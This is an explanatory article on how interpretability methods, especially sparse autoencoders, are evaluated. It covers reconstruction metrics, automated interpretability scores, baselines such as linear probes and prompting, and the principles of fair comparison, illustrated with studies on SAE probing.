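# Downstream benchmarks and required baselines for interpretability methods

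## Interpretability methods and how they are scored

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to show what a neural network represents internally and how the network uses it. A language model's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights set by training, and inspecting those weights directly doesn't explain the behaviour. Interpretability methods try to explain it, for instance by finding a pattern inside the network that appears whenever the text is in Arabic. Such an explanation can look convincing and still be wrong. It can also be right but reveal nothing beyond what researchers could have found with a method that requires much less work. Researchers use benchmarks (fixed tasks with fixed scores) and baselines (simpler or established methods tested on the same tasks) to catch both problems. Since 2023, much of the dispute over these benchmarks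 and baselines has concerned one method, the sparse autoencoder.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the activation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 numbers respectively.

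Researchers usually read activations from the residual stream, a running total that every layer adds to. A layer has two blocks: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector on its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update (leaving out normalization) in this form:

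$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Since both blocks only add, a late activation is the sum of everything the earlier layers added, which raises the question of whether we can split it back into meaningful parts.

Inspecting a layer's numbers one at a time is not enough to identify the concepts it represents. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model and found a neuron (one number inside the feed-forward block) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that a layer represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction (a particular combination of the numbers). This works reasonably well when few of the concepts are present at once.

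### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, small network that researchers train on a model's activations in order to find those directions. The model itself stays frozen. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of numbers $h$, usually much longer than $x$ and mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard equations:

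$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Training sets the matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the biases $b_E$ and $b_D$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_D$ is that latent's direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore the sum of a fixed bias and a few directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. Many papers call latents "features", but *Position* (2025) reserves "interpretable feature" for a latent whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept.

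The loss that training minimizes has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The right-hand term is a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most latents to zero.

A small example shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Suppose an activation is $x = (3, 4, 0.2)$ and the dictionary has the four directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction, which gives 3, 4, 0.2 and 5, and then adds biases of −5, −5, −5 and 0. ReLU turns the resulting −2, −1, −4.8 and 5 into 0, 0, 0 and 5, so only the fourth latent is active. The decoder (with no bias, for simplicity) multiplies the fourth direction by 5 and returns $(3, 4, 0)$, which gives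 a reconstruction error of $0.2^2 = 0.04$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty is 2.5 and the loss is 2.54. An SAE that set the first three latents to 3, 4 and 0.2 would reconstruct $x$ exactly, but its penalty, and therefore its loss, would be 0.5 × 7.2 = 3.6, so training favours the single latent. If legal text tends to produce activations along $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the fourth latent works as a detector for legal text, learned without labels.

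Real dictionaries are much larger, usually 16 to 128 times the length of the activation, according to Zhang and colleagues. Researchers choose how sparse to make them. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, they found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend in the curve to indicate a correct setting.

### Scores from reconstruction

Papers on new SAE designs in 2023 and 2024 mostly reported how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active on a token. For the toy activation, L0 is 1, compared with 3 for the exact copy. The simplest measure of reconstruction is mean squared error, the reconstruction term averaged over many activations. Allowing more active latents lowers the error, so researchers plot error against L0 and claim an improvement when a new design has lower error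 at the same L0.

Mean squared error treats every number in the activation alike, whether or not the model relies on it. Loss recovered gets round this by putting the reconstruction back into the running model and checking how well the model still predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the intact model's cross-entropy loss (its average penalty for poor predictions, so lower is better), $H^*$ is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. For example, if the losses were 3.00 for the intact model, 4.00 with zeros and 3.21 with the reconstruction, the score would be (3.21 − 4.00)/(3.00 − 4.00) = 0.79. Bricken and colleagues reported this same score, 79%, for the SAE they studied most, which had 4,096 latents. An SAE with 131,072 latents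 reached 94.5%.

The percentages make reconstructions look better than they are. The denominator is the increase in loss from zeroing the activation, so when that increase is very large, even a poor reconstruction scores well. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with reconstructions, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) rose from 25 to 40, which is a rise of about 0.47 in the loss. If zeroing that layer had raised the loss by 5, the same SAE would have scored about 91%. Bricken and colleagues were concerned instead that the last few percent may include a long tail of rare concepts and need far more latents than the first 79% did.

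### The automated interpretability score

Reconstruction scores do not touch the question of whether a person can understand the latents. To test that on thousands of latents at once, researchers took over a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had built for neurons. One language model writes a description, and a language model then tries to predict activations from the description alone. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues it runs like this:

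1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record the latent's value on every token, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest values, show five of them to GPT-4 together with the values, and ask for an explanation of when the latent fires.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the latent's value on each token of ten fragments, five from the high end and five at random.
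4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual values. That correlation is the score.

The paper reports results for the first five latents in the dictionary's arbitrary order, which avoids cherry-picking. A latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one for legal terms and court references scored 0.19. A third, which GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description was worse than having none.

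Other groups changed the last two steps. Karvonen and colleagues ask the judge to predict only which whole sequences will activate the latent, and score its accuracy on 14 sequences: two where the latent is strongest, two sampled in proportion to its strength, and ten chosen at random. This takes less compute and gives a score that is easier to interpret, but a judge that always answers "no" would be right 10 times out of 14 if the latent is so rare that none of the ten random sequences activates it. Bricken and colleagues kept the correlation but drew half of their text samples from across the latent's whole range of values, because many neurons that respond to unrelated things seem to respond to only one when judged by their strongest examples.

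In its post on the original neuron work, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly (a little over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had one that reached 0.8) and that even a high-scoring explanation only describes a correlation, which may not hold on unfamiliar text. The paper *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later tested these explanations, which GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. One test checked whether a neuron fires on all and only the text that its explanation picks out, and the other, a causal test, checked whether intervening on the neuron has the effect the explanation predicts. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the interventions produced almost none of the predicted effects.

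### Hand-picked latents

Papers also presented individual latents alongside the scores, and these examples probably did more than any score to make SAEs popular. Bricken and colleagues presented one for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share is 98% when the latent is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active. They called the latents in that part of the paper "cherry-picked" for ease of analysis. To assess the rest, one team member rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 and the median sample from a latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. This blind rating is better evidence than the chosen examples, though it relies on one rater and only 162 latents and neurons in all.

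A few months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Anthropic highlighted latents for San Francisco, lithium and immunology, as well as the most famous latent, which fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. In its *Golden Gate Claude* demonstration, Anthropic turned this latent up, and the model's answers began to focus on the bridge. Changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs is called steering.

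The steering result is evidence that the latent affects the model, but the evidence for its name is weaker. The reading notes *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argue that this latent is mostly active on text unrelated to the Golden Gate Bridge, so a label based on its strongest examples gives false confidence. The Arabic latent's label has the same problem at low activations.

### Proxy metrics and downstream tasks

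Cunningham and colleagues treat each activation as a sparse sum of unknown true directions $g_j$, and a good dictionary as one that contains a close match for every direction. If these directions were known, an SAE could be scored by counting matches, and all of the scores above would matter less, but nobody knows the true directions for any language model. Early on, Bricken and colleagues relied on toy models with known features. For the real model, they spent some time looking for a single number to guide their work but found nothing satisfactory. For example, a measure based on total information did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed.

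L0, mean squared error and loss recovered are proxy metrics. They are easy to compute, and researchers assume that they track usefulness. Karvonen and colleagues give the counterexample of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. Such an SAE can hold a separate latent for every activation the model produces, with that activation as its direction, so exactly one latent fires each time and the reconstruction is perfect. Every reconstruction score is at its best, but the SAE is a lookup table that explains nothing about the model. The automated score as Cunningham and colleagues ran it might also miss the problem, because their protocol skips any latent that is active in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, and nearly every latent in the table would be that rare.

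A downstream task has a measure of success that is defined independently of the interpretability method. For example, a classifier that uses the latents can be tested on false statements it has never seen, and an edited model can be tested on whether it has lost its knowledge of dangerous biology and kept the rest. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, argue that if SAEs improve our understanding of networks, they should improve results on some real task that is hard to fake. Karvonen and colleagues, whose SAEBench runs SAEs through eight evaluations, found that gains on proxy metrics do not reliably lead to better practical performance.

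### The simple methods

A downstream task also lets methods compete that have no dictionary at all, and the same few turn up in almost every comparison.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a labeled concept. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labeled examples for training. It learns a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$, usually by logistic regression, and predicts the concept when $w \cdot x + b$ is above a threshold, where $x$ is the activation vector. Kantamneni and colleagues score probes by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks an example with the concept above one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5.

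Difference-in-means needs labels too but no training. Average the activations of examples with the concept, average those without it, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

Researchers can use the direction $v$ to detect the concept, by measuring how far a new activation points along it, or to steer the model, by adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations as the model runs. SAE researchers also apply the same subtraction to latents when they need to choose the few that belong to a concept.

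Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of activations varies most, ranked by variance. Like an SAE, it needs no labels, but it can return no more directions than the activation has dimensions, and it does not optimize for sparsity. Keeping all the components therefore gives perfect reconstruction at an L0 about equal to the number of dimensions.

Prompting uses no activations. The researcher asks the model whether a passage is about bridges, or instructs it to mention a bridge in every answer.

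Researchers compared SAEs with simple methods from the start. Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with random directions, PCA and a related method called independent component analysis (ICA). The latents scored much higher in the early layers, about the same as ICA by layer 4, and barely higher in the last layer. But the comparison used the automated interpretability score, so a higher score meant only that GPT-4 could describe the latents better. The Golden Gate Claude demonstration included no such comparison, although a prompt can also make a chatbot keep talking about a bridge. Training an SAE takes a lot of computing, while prompting requires no training. The question for SAEs, as for any interpretability method, is what they add that a simpler method does not.

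## What makes a comparison fair

Whether an interpretability method adds anything depends on what researchers compare it with and what they give each method to work with. Suppose a team trains an SAE, uses labeled passages to pick the latent that best separates legal text from other text, and treats that latent as a detector. On new passages it reaches an AUC of 0.92, which means it ranks a random legal passage above a random non-legal one 92% of the time.

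The latent scores 0.92 and chance is 0.50, so the latent clearly responds to something about legal text. The team then trains a classifier on word counts alone. By counting words such as "plaintiff" and "hereby", it reaches 0.88 without using the model, which reduces the latent's lead from 0.42 to 0.04. Finally, the team trains a linear probe on the same activations and labeled passages. The probe reaches 0.94, so it misranks 6 pairs in 100, while the latent misranks 8. The latent's score is the same in all three comparisons, but the comparison with the probe shows that the latent adds nothing on this task.

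The gap between latent and probe could still be noise if the test set is small. With 100 passages, half of them legal, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the gap. With 2,000 passages, the standard error falls to about 0.006. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, treat a formal comparison that accounts for such noise as necessary for any claim that a method works. They reviewed 121 supervised learning papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference and found such a comparison in 3% of them.

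### Baselines, random controls, ablations and skylines

A fair comparison runs the baseline and the new method on the same task and data, and scores them the same way. Király and colleagues separate uninformed baselines, which stand in for guessing, from state-of-the-art ones. A paper needs the first kind to claim that its method beats guessing, and the second to claim that it beats the best existing method. In their sample, 91% of papers reported no uninformed baseline, and 55% reported a state-of-the-art one. Beating a baseline doesn't explain why a method does better or show that it would beat methods that weren't tested.

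A random control is the same method with an essential part randomized. The team could pick a latent at random, or train the SAE on a copy of the model with random weights, and keep the rest of the procedure the same. If the control also scored 0.90, very little of the 0.92 would come from what the model had learned. Beating the control is easy, though, because even counting words does better than a random latent. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a control like this to test their procedure for choosing steering latents, and the chosen latents steered better than random ones.

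An ablation removes one component of a method and reruns the rest, to measure how much that component contributes. The procedure of Jørgensen and Hansen filtered latents partly by an estimate of how well each one steers the model's output. When they dropped that filter, steering got only modestly worse. An ablation compares a method with a reduced version of itself, so it can't show that the whole thing is worth using. (Interpretability papers also use "ablation" for deleting a latent or neuron from a running model. That is an intervention on the model, not a comparison of methods.)

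A skyline is a method with extra information, which researchers use to estimate the best score attainable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built one for a task where a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They labeled each sentence with three attributes (the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first) and computed a direction for every value of every attribute. *SAGE* (2024) sets out the calculation, which is a least-squares fit. It finds the directions $u$ that minimize

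$$\sum_{p} \Big\| a(p) - \bar{a} - \sum_{i} u_{i,\,v_i(p)} \Big\|^2$$

where $a(p)$ is the activation for sentence $p$, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation, and $v_i(p)$ is the value of attribute $i$ in that sentence. The resulting dictionary approximated the activations well with as few as three active directions, and swapping a single direction edited a single attribute. An SAE has to find such directions without the attribute labels, so falling short of the skyline is no disgrace. But the skyline proves that a good sparse dictionary exists for this task. If an SAE does badly there, the task isn't to blame.

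The linear probe in the legal example is a baseline because the team also used labels to pick the latent. If the team had found the latent by reading descriptions, with no labeled passages, the probe would have used information that the team lacked, and 0.94 would be a skyline.

### What both sides must share

It is easy to miscount the labels an SAE method uses, because the SAE trains without labels but choosing a few of its thousands of latents usually requires them. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues used the same labeled examples to choose latents and to train the probes they compared against.

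Access to the model matters as much. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) examined methods that insert a model's activations into a second language model, often a copy of the first, which then answers questions about them in plain text. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, a method called LIT averaged 0.64 with Llama 3.1 8B, and one called Patchscopes averaged 0.38. The same Llama model, given the original text and no activations, also averaged 0.64. With Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The baseline tied or beat both methods with less access to the model, which is a worse result for them than losing to a baseline with equal access. Their scores on these questions can't be evidence that they extract anything from the activations beyond the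 input text.

Access also includes which tokens and layers a method may use. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use every token in a passage, those probes beat baselines restricted to the last token on 19.6% of datasets. When the baselines could use every token too, the figure fell to 8.7%. Their choice of layer favoured the baselines instead, because they ran all tasks on the layer where the baselines did best on average. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni and Engels, objected that some concepts may have clean SAE latents only at other layers. The reply was that this probably didn't make a big difference, though it does favour the baselines somewhat.

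Compute is hard to match because methods use it at different times. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Their two rules for a fair test are to compare at equal accuracy or equal runtime, and to compare with an efficient standard solver. They also note that speed comparisons leave out the compute used to generate data and train the network. Leaving out training compute also makes SAEs look more efficient than they are. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train but can serve many concepts, so if training takes $C$ and researchers use the SAE for $n$ tasks, each task's total is $C/n$ plus the compute for the task itself. A researcher studying a new model has to spend all of $C$, but none of it if they can download a released SAE. A paper should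 probably report compute both with and without $C$.

Unequal tuning can make one method look better than another when it isn't. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Most of the speedups that earlier papers had claimed over AdamW, the standard optimizer, disappeared once every optimizer was properly tuned. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that the bias can also favor AdamW, because settings suited to it may handicap a new optimizer.

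SAE research has examples of both precautions. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each probing method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, wanted to detect harmful requests to a chat model, but they had trained their SAEs on ordinary pretraining text. To avoid putting the SAEs at a disadvantage, they trained them further on conversations before drawing a conclusion. The SAEs improved but still did worse than a linear probe, and the extra training makes this negative result more convincing.

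Finally, a fair comparison gives every method the same freedom to pick its best result afterwards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten SAEs all have a true AUC of 0.90 and that measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the ten will score about 0.915 on average, while an equally good baseline with one attempt will score about 0.90. Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this problem with a design they call the "quiver of arrows". They pick the best baseline on validation data (examples set aside for choosing between methods) and score it on separate test data. Then they add SAE probes to the pool and repeat. The change in test score measures what SAEs add to the other methods. In their post, Kantamneni and Engels recall early wins for SAEs on noisy datasets, which they found by choosing the method with the higher test score. They could not reliably predict the winner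 from validation scores. The design assumes that validation data resemble test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared two fixed methods directly when data were mislabeled or shifted.

The table lists what each main method needs. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, is listed with the simple methods because it is a common alternative to steering.

| Method | Labeled examples | Access | Training cost | Main choices to tune |
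|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with a classifier | Yes | Text only | Very low | Vocabulary, penalty on large weights |
| Prompting | None, or a few in the prompt | Text in and out | None | Wording |
| Difference-in-means | Yes | Activations | Two averages | Layer, token, steering strength |
| Linear probe | Yes | Activations | Low, for each concept | Layer, token, penalty on large weights |
| PCA | Only to choose components | Activations | Low | Layer, number of components |
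| SAE | Only to choose or name latents | Activations from a large body of text | High, for each layer | Dictionary size, sparsity, number of latents used |
| Fine-tuning | Examples of the wanted output | Weights | Moderate, for each behaviour | Learning rate, length of training |

### The argument for requiring baselines

The case for making such comparisons compulsory has three premises:

1. A method earns credit on a task for what it adds there.
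2. If a simpler method with the same access does as well, the experiment has shown no addition on that task.
3. Authors rarely look for strong rivals unasked.

So reviewers and benchmark designers should require the comparison.

The opening premise holds for claims of usefulness if "adds" covers more than accuracy. Király and colleagues accept a method that is no more accurate than its rivals, provided it improves on something else, such as running time. SAEs may have such an advantage. A latent for question marks led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless half of their training data contained questions. They aren't sure they would have spotted the flaw with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and Engels eventually found similar flaws in other datasets with ordinary probes, but report that finding them was considerably easier with SAEs and the existing tools for browsing latents.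 Researchers could test that claim by measuring how much of their time each approach takes.

Under premise 2, a method that ties with a baseline gets no credit from that experiment, but it may still be useful elsewhere. Two methods can also tie on average while succeeding on different datasets, which is why the quiver design tests them in combination. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to the DeepMind post, adds that a baseline's win is partly evidence about the task. If a method that explains nothing about the model does well, the task was easier than people thought, and interpretability in general is less necessary for it. He counts linear probes among such methods when researchers use them only as classifiers.

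Most of the evidence that authors' comparisons tend to favor their own methods comes from outside interpretability. McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver for fluid equations, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline. When they reran ten comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method won seven. Papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) describes one way researchers bias a comparison without fraud, which is to try datasets until they find one on which the new method does well.

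There is less evidence within interpretability. *Position* reports that 77% of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 proposed a new method, but this doesn't show how good their baselines were. The most direct account comes from Kantamneni and Engels, who wanted SAEs to win and say they were "initially tricked" by promising results that vanished when they worked on the baselines. They thought only SAEs could expose certain dataset flaws until their supervisor, Neel Nanda, suggested running an ordinary probe over general text as a sanity check, and they found that it exposed them too. Saying that papers "rarely" report strong baselines is probably an overstatement, since 55% of the NeurIPS papers reported a state-of-the-art baseline, but the argument only requires that papers often don't.

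All 76 fluid papers had a baseline of some kind, so requiring only "a baseline" would have ruled out none of the 60 papers with weak baselines. A useful rule has to require a strong baseline under matched conditions, and researchers have proposed several versions.

### Objections to the requirement

An unsupervised method should be compared with a supervised probe when labels exist, because a researcher who has labels can use a probe. Some researchers think the probe is the wrong baseline. One commenter on the DeepMind post called the linear probe "in some sense the optimal tool for the job" when clean labels exist, and pointed out that an SAE's latents carry less information than the activations they come from, so it isn't surprising when SAEs do worse. The objection is stronger where labels are missing. Marks argues that interpretability is most valuable when nobody has data that isolate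 the unwanted concept, and a person must judge from the latents which ones to remove. The right baselines there are other methods that need no such labels. In his example of removing gender from a classifier of professions, deleting gendered words from the text worked well. Another participant doubted that such data would often be missing, since the effort spent on interpretability could be spent collecting them. Discovering concepts that nobody thought to label is a separate use, and tests with known labels don't measure it.

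Prompting is a fair baseline for steering when the goal is to control what a model writes. Jørgensen and Hansen note that it "can seem unfair" because developers train models to follow instructions, which does give prompting an advantage. But someone who wants a model to talk about baseball can type the request, and has no reason to care about the training that makes it work. Jørgensen and Hansen largely accept this. By choosing latents with labeled data and setting the steering strength separately for each one, they brought SAEs close to a fine-tuning baseline on the AxBench steering benchmark, though still below prompting. They call steering with latents "controlled damage" that is less useful in production, and see its value in checking whether a latent's label describes its causal effect. Prompting is not an alternative way to do that check, and a randomly chosen latent is the better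 baseline for it.

A new method also deserves time to develop. Kantamneni and Engels note that many great scientific advances took years to prove useful, and that deep learning advanced well ahead of its theory. *Position* replies that deep learning always had a clear signal of progress, in the form of better predictions on shared benchmarks, while explainability has none. Methods can be required to compare against baselines without being required to beat them. Smith and colleagues would have found a close result encouraging if the SAE had worked in a substantially different way from the baseline, and they point out that a test the method fails can still be used to measure later versions.

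The hardest objection to answer is that a method may explain a model without performing better at anything. Marks expects that even a perfect SAE, with every latent understandable and nothing missing, might not yield probes that generalize much better than ordinary ones. *Position* exempts research whose main goal is scientific understanding from its criticism. If a paper claims only to explain, comparing detection scores is the wrong test, but its explanation still needs to be compared with another. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) opens with two peer-reviewed, seemingly credible studies that proposed competing explanations for the same mechanism in a neural network. Researchers can look for a change to part of the network for which the explanations predict different results, then make that change and check the result.

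## Linear probes as the comparison for detecting a concept

SAEs and simple methods are easiest to compare on detecting a labeled concept, because both produce classifiers that can be scored against the same labels. The usual baseline is a linear probe on the model's activations. In two careful studies from 2025, linear probes outperformed SAEs on this task.

### Dense and sparse probes

Researchers call a linear probe "dense" when it can put a weight on every number in the activation. To fit one by logistic regression, take $n$ labeled activations $x_i$, with $y_i = 1$ for examples that have the concept and $y_i = -1$ for the rest. Training looks for the weights $w$ and bias $b$ that minimize

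$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \alpha \|w\|_2^2$$

The sum grows when the probe puts examples on the wrong side, and the term with $\alpha$ penalizes large weights. Activations in Gemma 2 9B, the main model in both studies, have 3,584 numbers, and Kantamneni and colleagues never trained on more than 1,024 examples. When a probe has more weights than training examples, some setting of the weights will almost always separate the examples perfectly, and the penalty determines which such setting training produces.

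A k-sparse probe works on an SAE's latents and ignores all but $k$ of them:

1. Run the SAE's encoder on every training activation.
2. For each latent, compute its average value on examples with the concept and on examples without it, and take the absolute difference.
3. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression on those $k$ values alone.

Suppose the concept is legal text. A latent for court names averages 4.0 on legal passages and 0.2 on others, a latent for Latin phrases averages 1.5 and 0.3, and a latent for commas averages 6.0 and 5.5. The differences are 3.8, 1.2 and 0.5, so at $k = 2$ the probe uses court names and Latin phrases. This ranking doesn't account for how much each latent varies, so a large, noisy latent can be chosen over a small, reliable one. That may not matter much in practice, since Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who studied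 harmful requests at Google DeepMind, got similar results when they chose latents with a regression that drives most weights to zero.

The sparse probe might do better even though the SAE has discarded some information. Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn, which are noise, found only in the training examples; spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original data but fail elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. A probe with 16 weights can't fit much noise. And if the concept is a simple combination of a few ideas, each with its own latent, a sparse probe should find those latents, while a dense probe can also pick up hundreds of weak correlations that won't hold on new data.

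This argument has two weak points. Smith and colleagues later recognized that a spurious correlation can have its own latent, just as clean as the true signal's. Choosing 16 latents out of 131,000 based on a few examples is another way to fit noise.

### The 113-dataset study

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The questions include whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a tweet expresses happiness, whether a headline ran on the front page, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They took the layer 20 activation on the last token of each prompt and used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that DeepMind trained.

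The pool of baselines had five kinds of classifier, all working on raw activations:

- logistic regression;
- logistic regression on the leading principal components;
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels an example by the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers.

The SAE probes used logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents, from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. Kantamneni and colleagues chose these settings using test scores from a preliminary run, averaged over all datasets. They acknowledge that this leaks a little test information, in the SAEs' favour. In that run, scores rose with the number of latents used, $k$, on almost every dataset, which means few of the concepts were captured entirely by one or two latents.

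The main test was the "quiver of arrows" described earlier, with direct comparisons for mislabeled and shifted data.

| Regime | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: up to 1,024 training examples | Pool with and without SAEs | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; slight decrease in the pool's score |
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Pool with and without SAEs | No meaningful average gain at any size |
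| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Pool with and without SAEs | No meaningful average gain at any share |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped labels, from 0 to 50% | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | 8 datasets, each with 300 altered test examples | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The result for scarce data is probably the most damaging to SAE probes, because a probe with few weights should help most when data is scarce. With a handful of examples, several methods reach a perfect validation score, and the study broke those ties in favour of the SAE probe. If SAE probes had generalized better from the smallest samples, the pool's test score would therefore have risen.

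The pool test is also biased against SAE probes, because adding several at once creates more chances for one to get a lucky validation score and then do badly on the test. Kantamneni and colleagues point this out, and also compared the best SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes still had the lower average in every regime. They repeated the first four regimes on Llama 3.1 8B, with different SAEs, and again found no improvement on average. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs tended to have higher probing scores, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

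### When the text changes

Covariate shift means the test examples look different from the training examples while the concept stays the same. For three of the eight datasets, the study changed the language of the text. For others, it changed how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

One task was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. Kantamneni and colleagues then had the phrase translated into 15 languages. The latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. Its automated description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", does not indicate this limit.

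They also tested whether spurious latents were lowering the performance of otherwise good probes. For three tasks, they took the top eight latents and asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank them by relevance, using only their descriptions. Dropping the low-ranked latents raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task needed all eight. These gains are much smaller than the drop caused by the shift. The ranking was also unreliable. For "living room", the latent that o1 ranked last, described as scientific and laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences, at 0.648. The main problem was therefore that the relevant latents covered less than their descriptions implied, not that the probes included spurious ones.

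### Early wins that a stronger baseline matched

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a set of synthetic texts about biological weapons. They took each latent's highest value in the prompt, so the probe could use evidence from every token. For the baseline, they did the same with each number in the activation. This method suits latents better than raw activations. A latent is meant to have a meaning of its own, so its maximum indicates whether that concept came up anywhere in the prompt. A single number in the residual stream usually has no such meaning, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling activations this way works poorly.

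They built a baseline better suited to raw activations. It learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and computes

$$\sum_{t} \text{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

where $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$. The softmax turns the values $x_t \cdot q$ into weights that sum to one, so $q$ learns which tokens matter and $v$ learns how to read the concept from them. This is the baseline that cut the win rate of multi-token SAE probes from 19.6% to 8.7%. SAE probes limited to the last token had won on only 2.2% of datasets. The three percentages match 9, 4 and 1 wins out of 46 datasets, so the reversal rests on a handful of cases. It is still enough to undercut the earlier claim, which rested on a single dataset. Another positive result, from Gallifant and colleagues in 2025, has a similar weakness, since they compared multi-token SAE probes with baselines that saw a single token.

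An SAE also helped expose a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, but an ordinary probe pointed to the same flaw. One SAE latent told the two kinds of writing apart with an AUC of 0.82, yet fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. It could separate them because AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most to punctuation.

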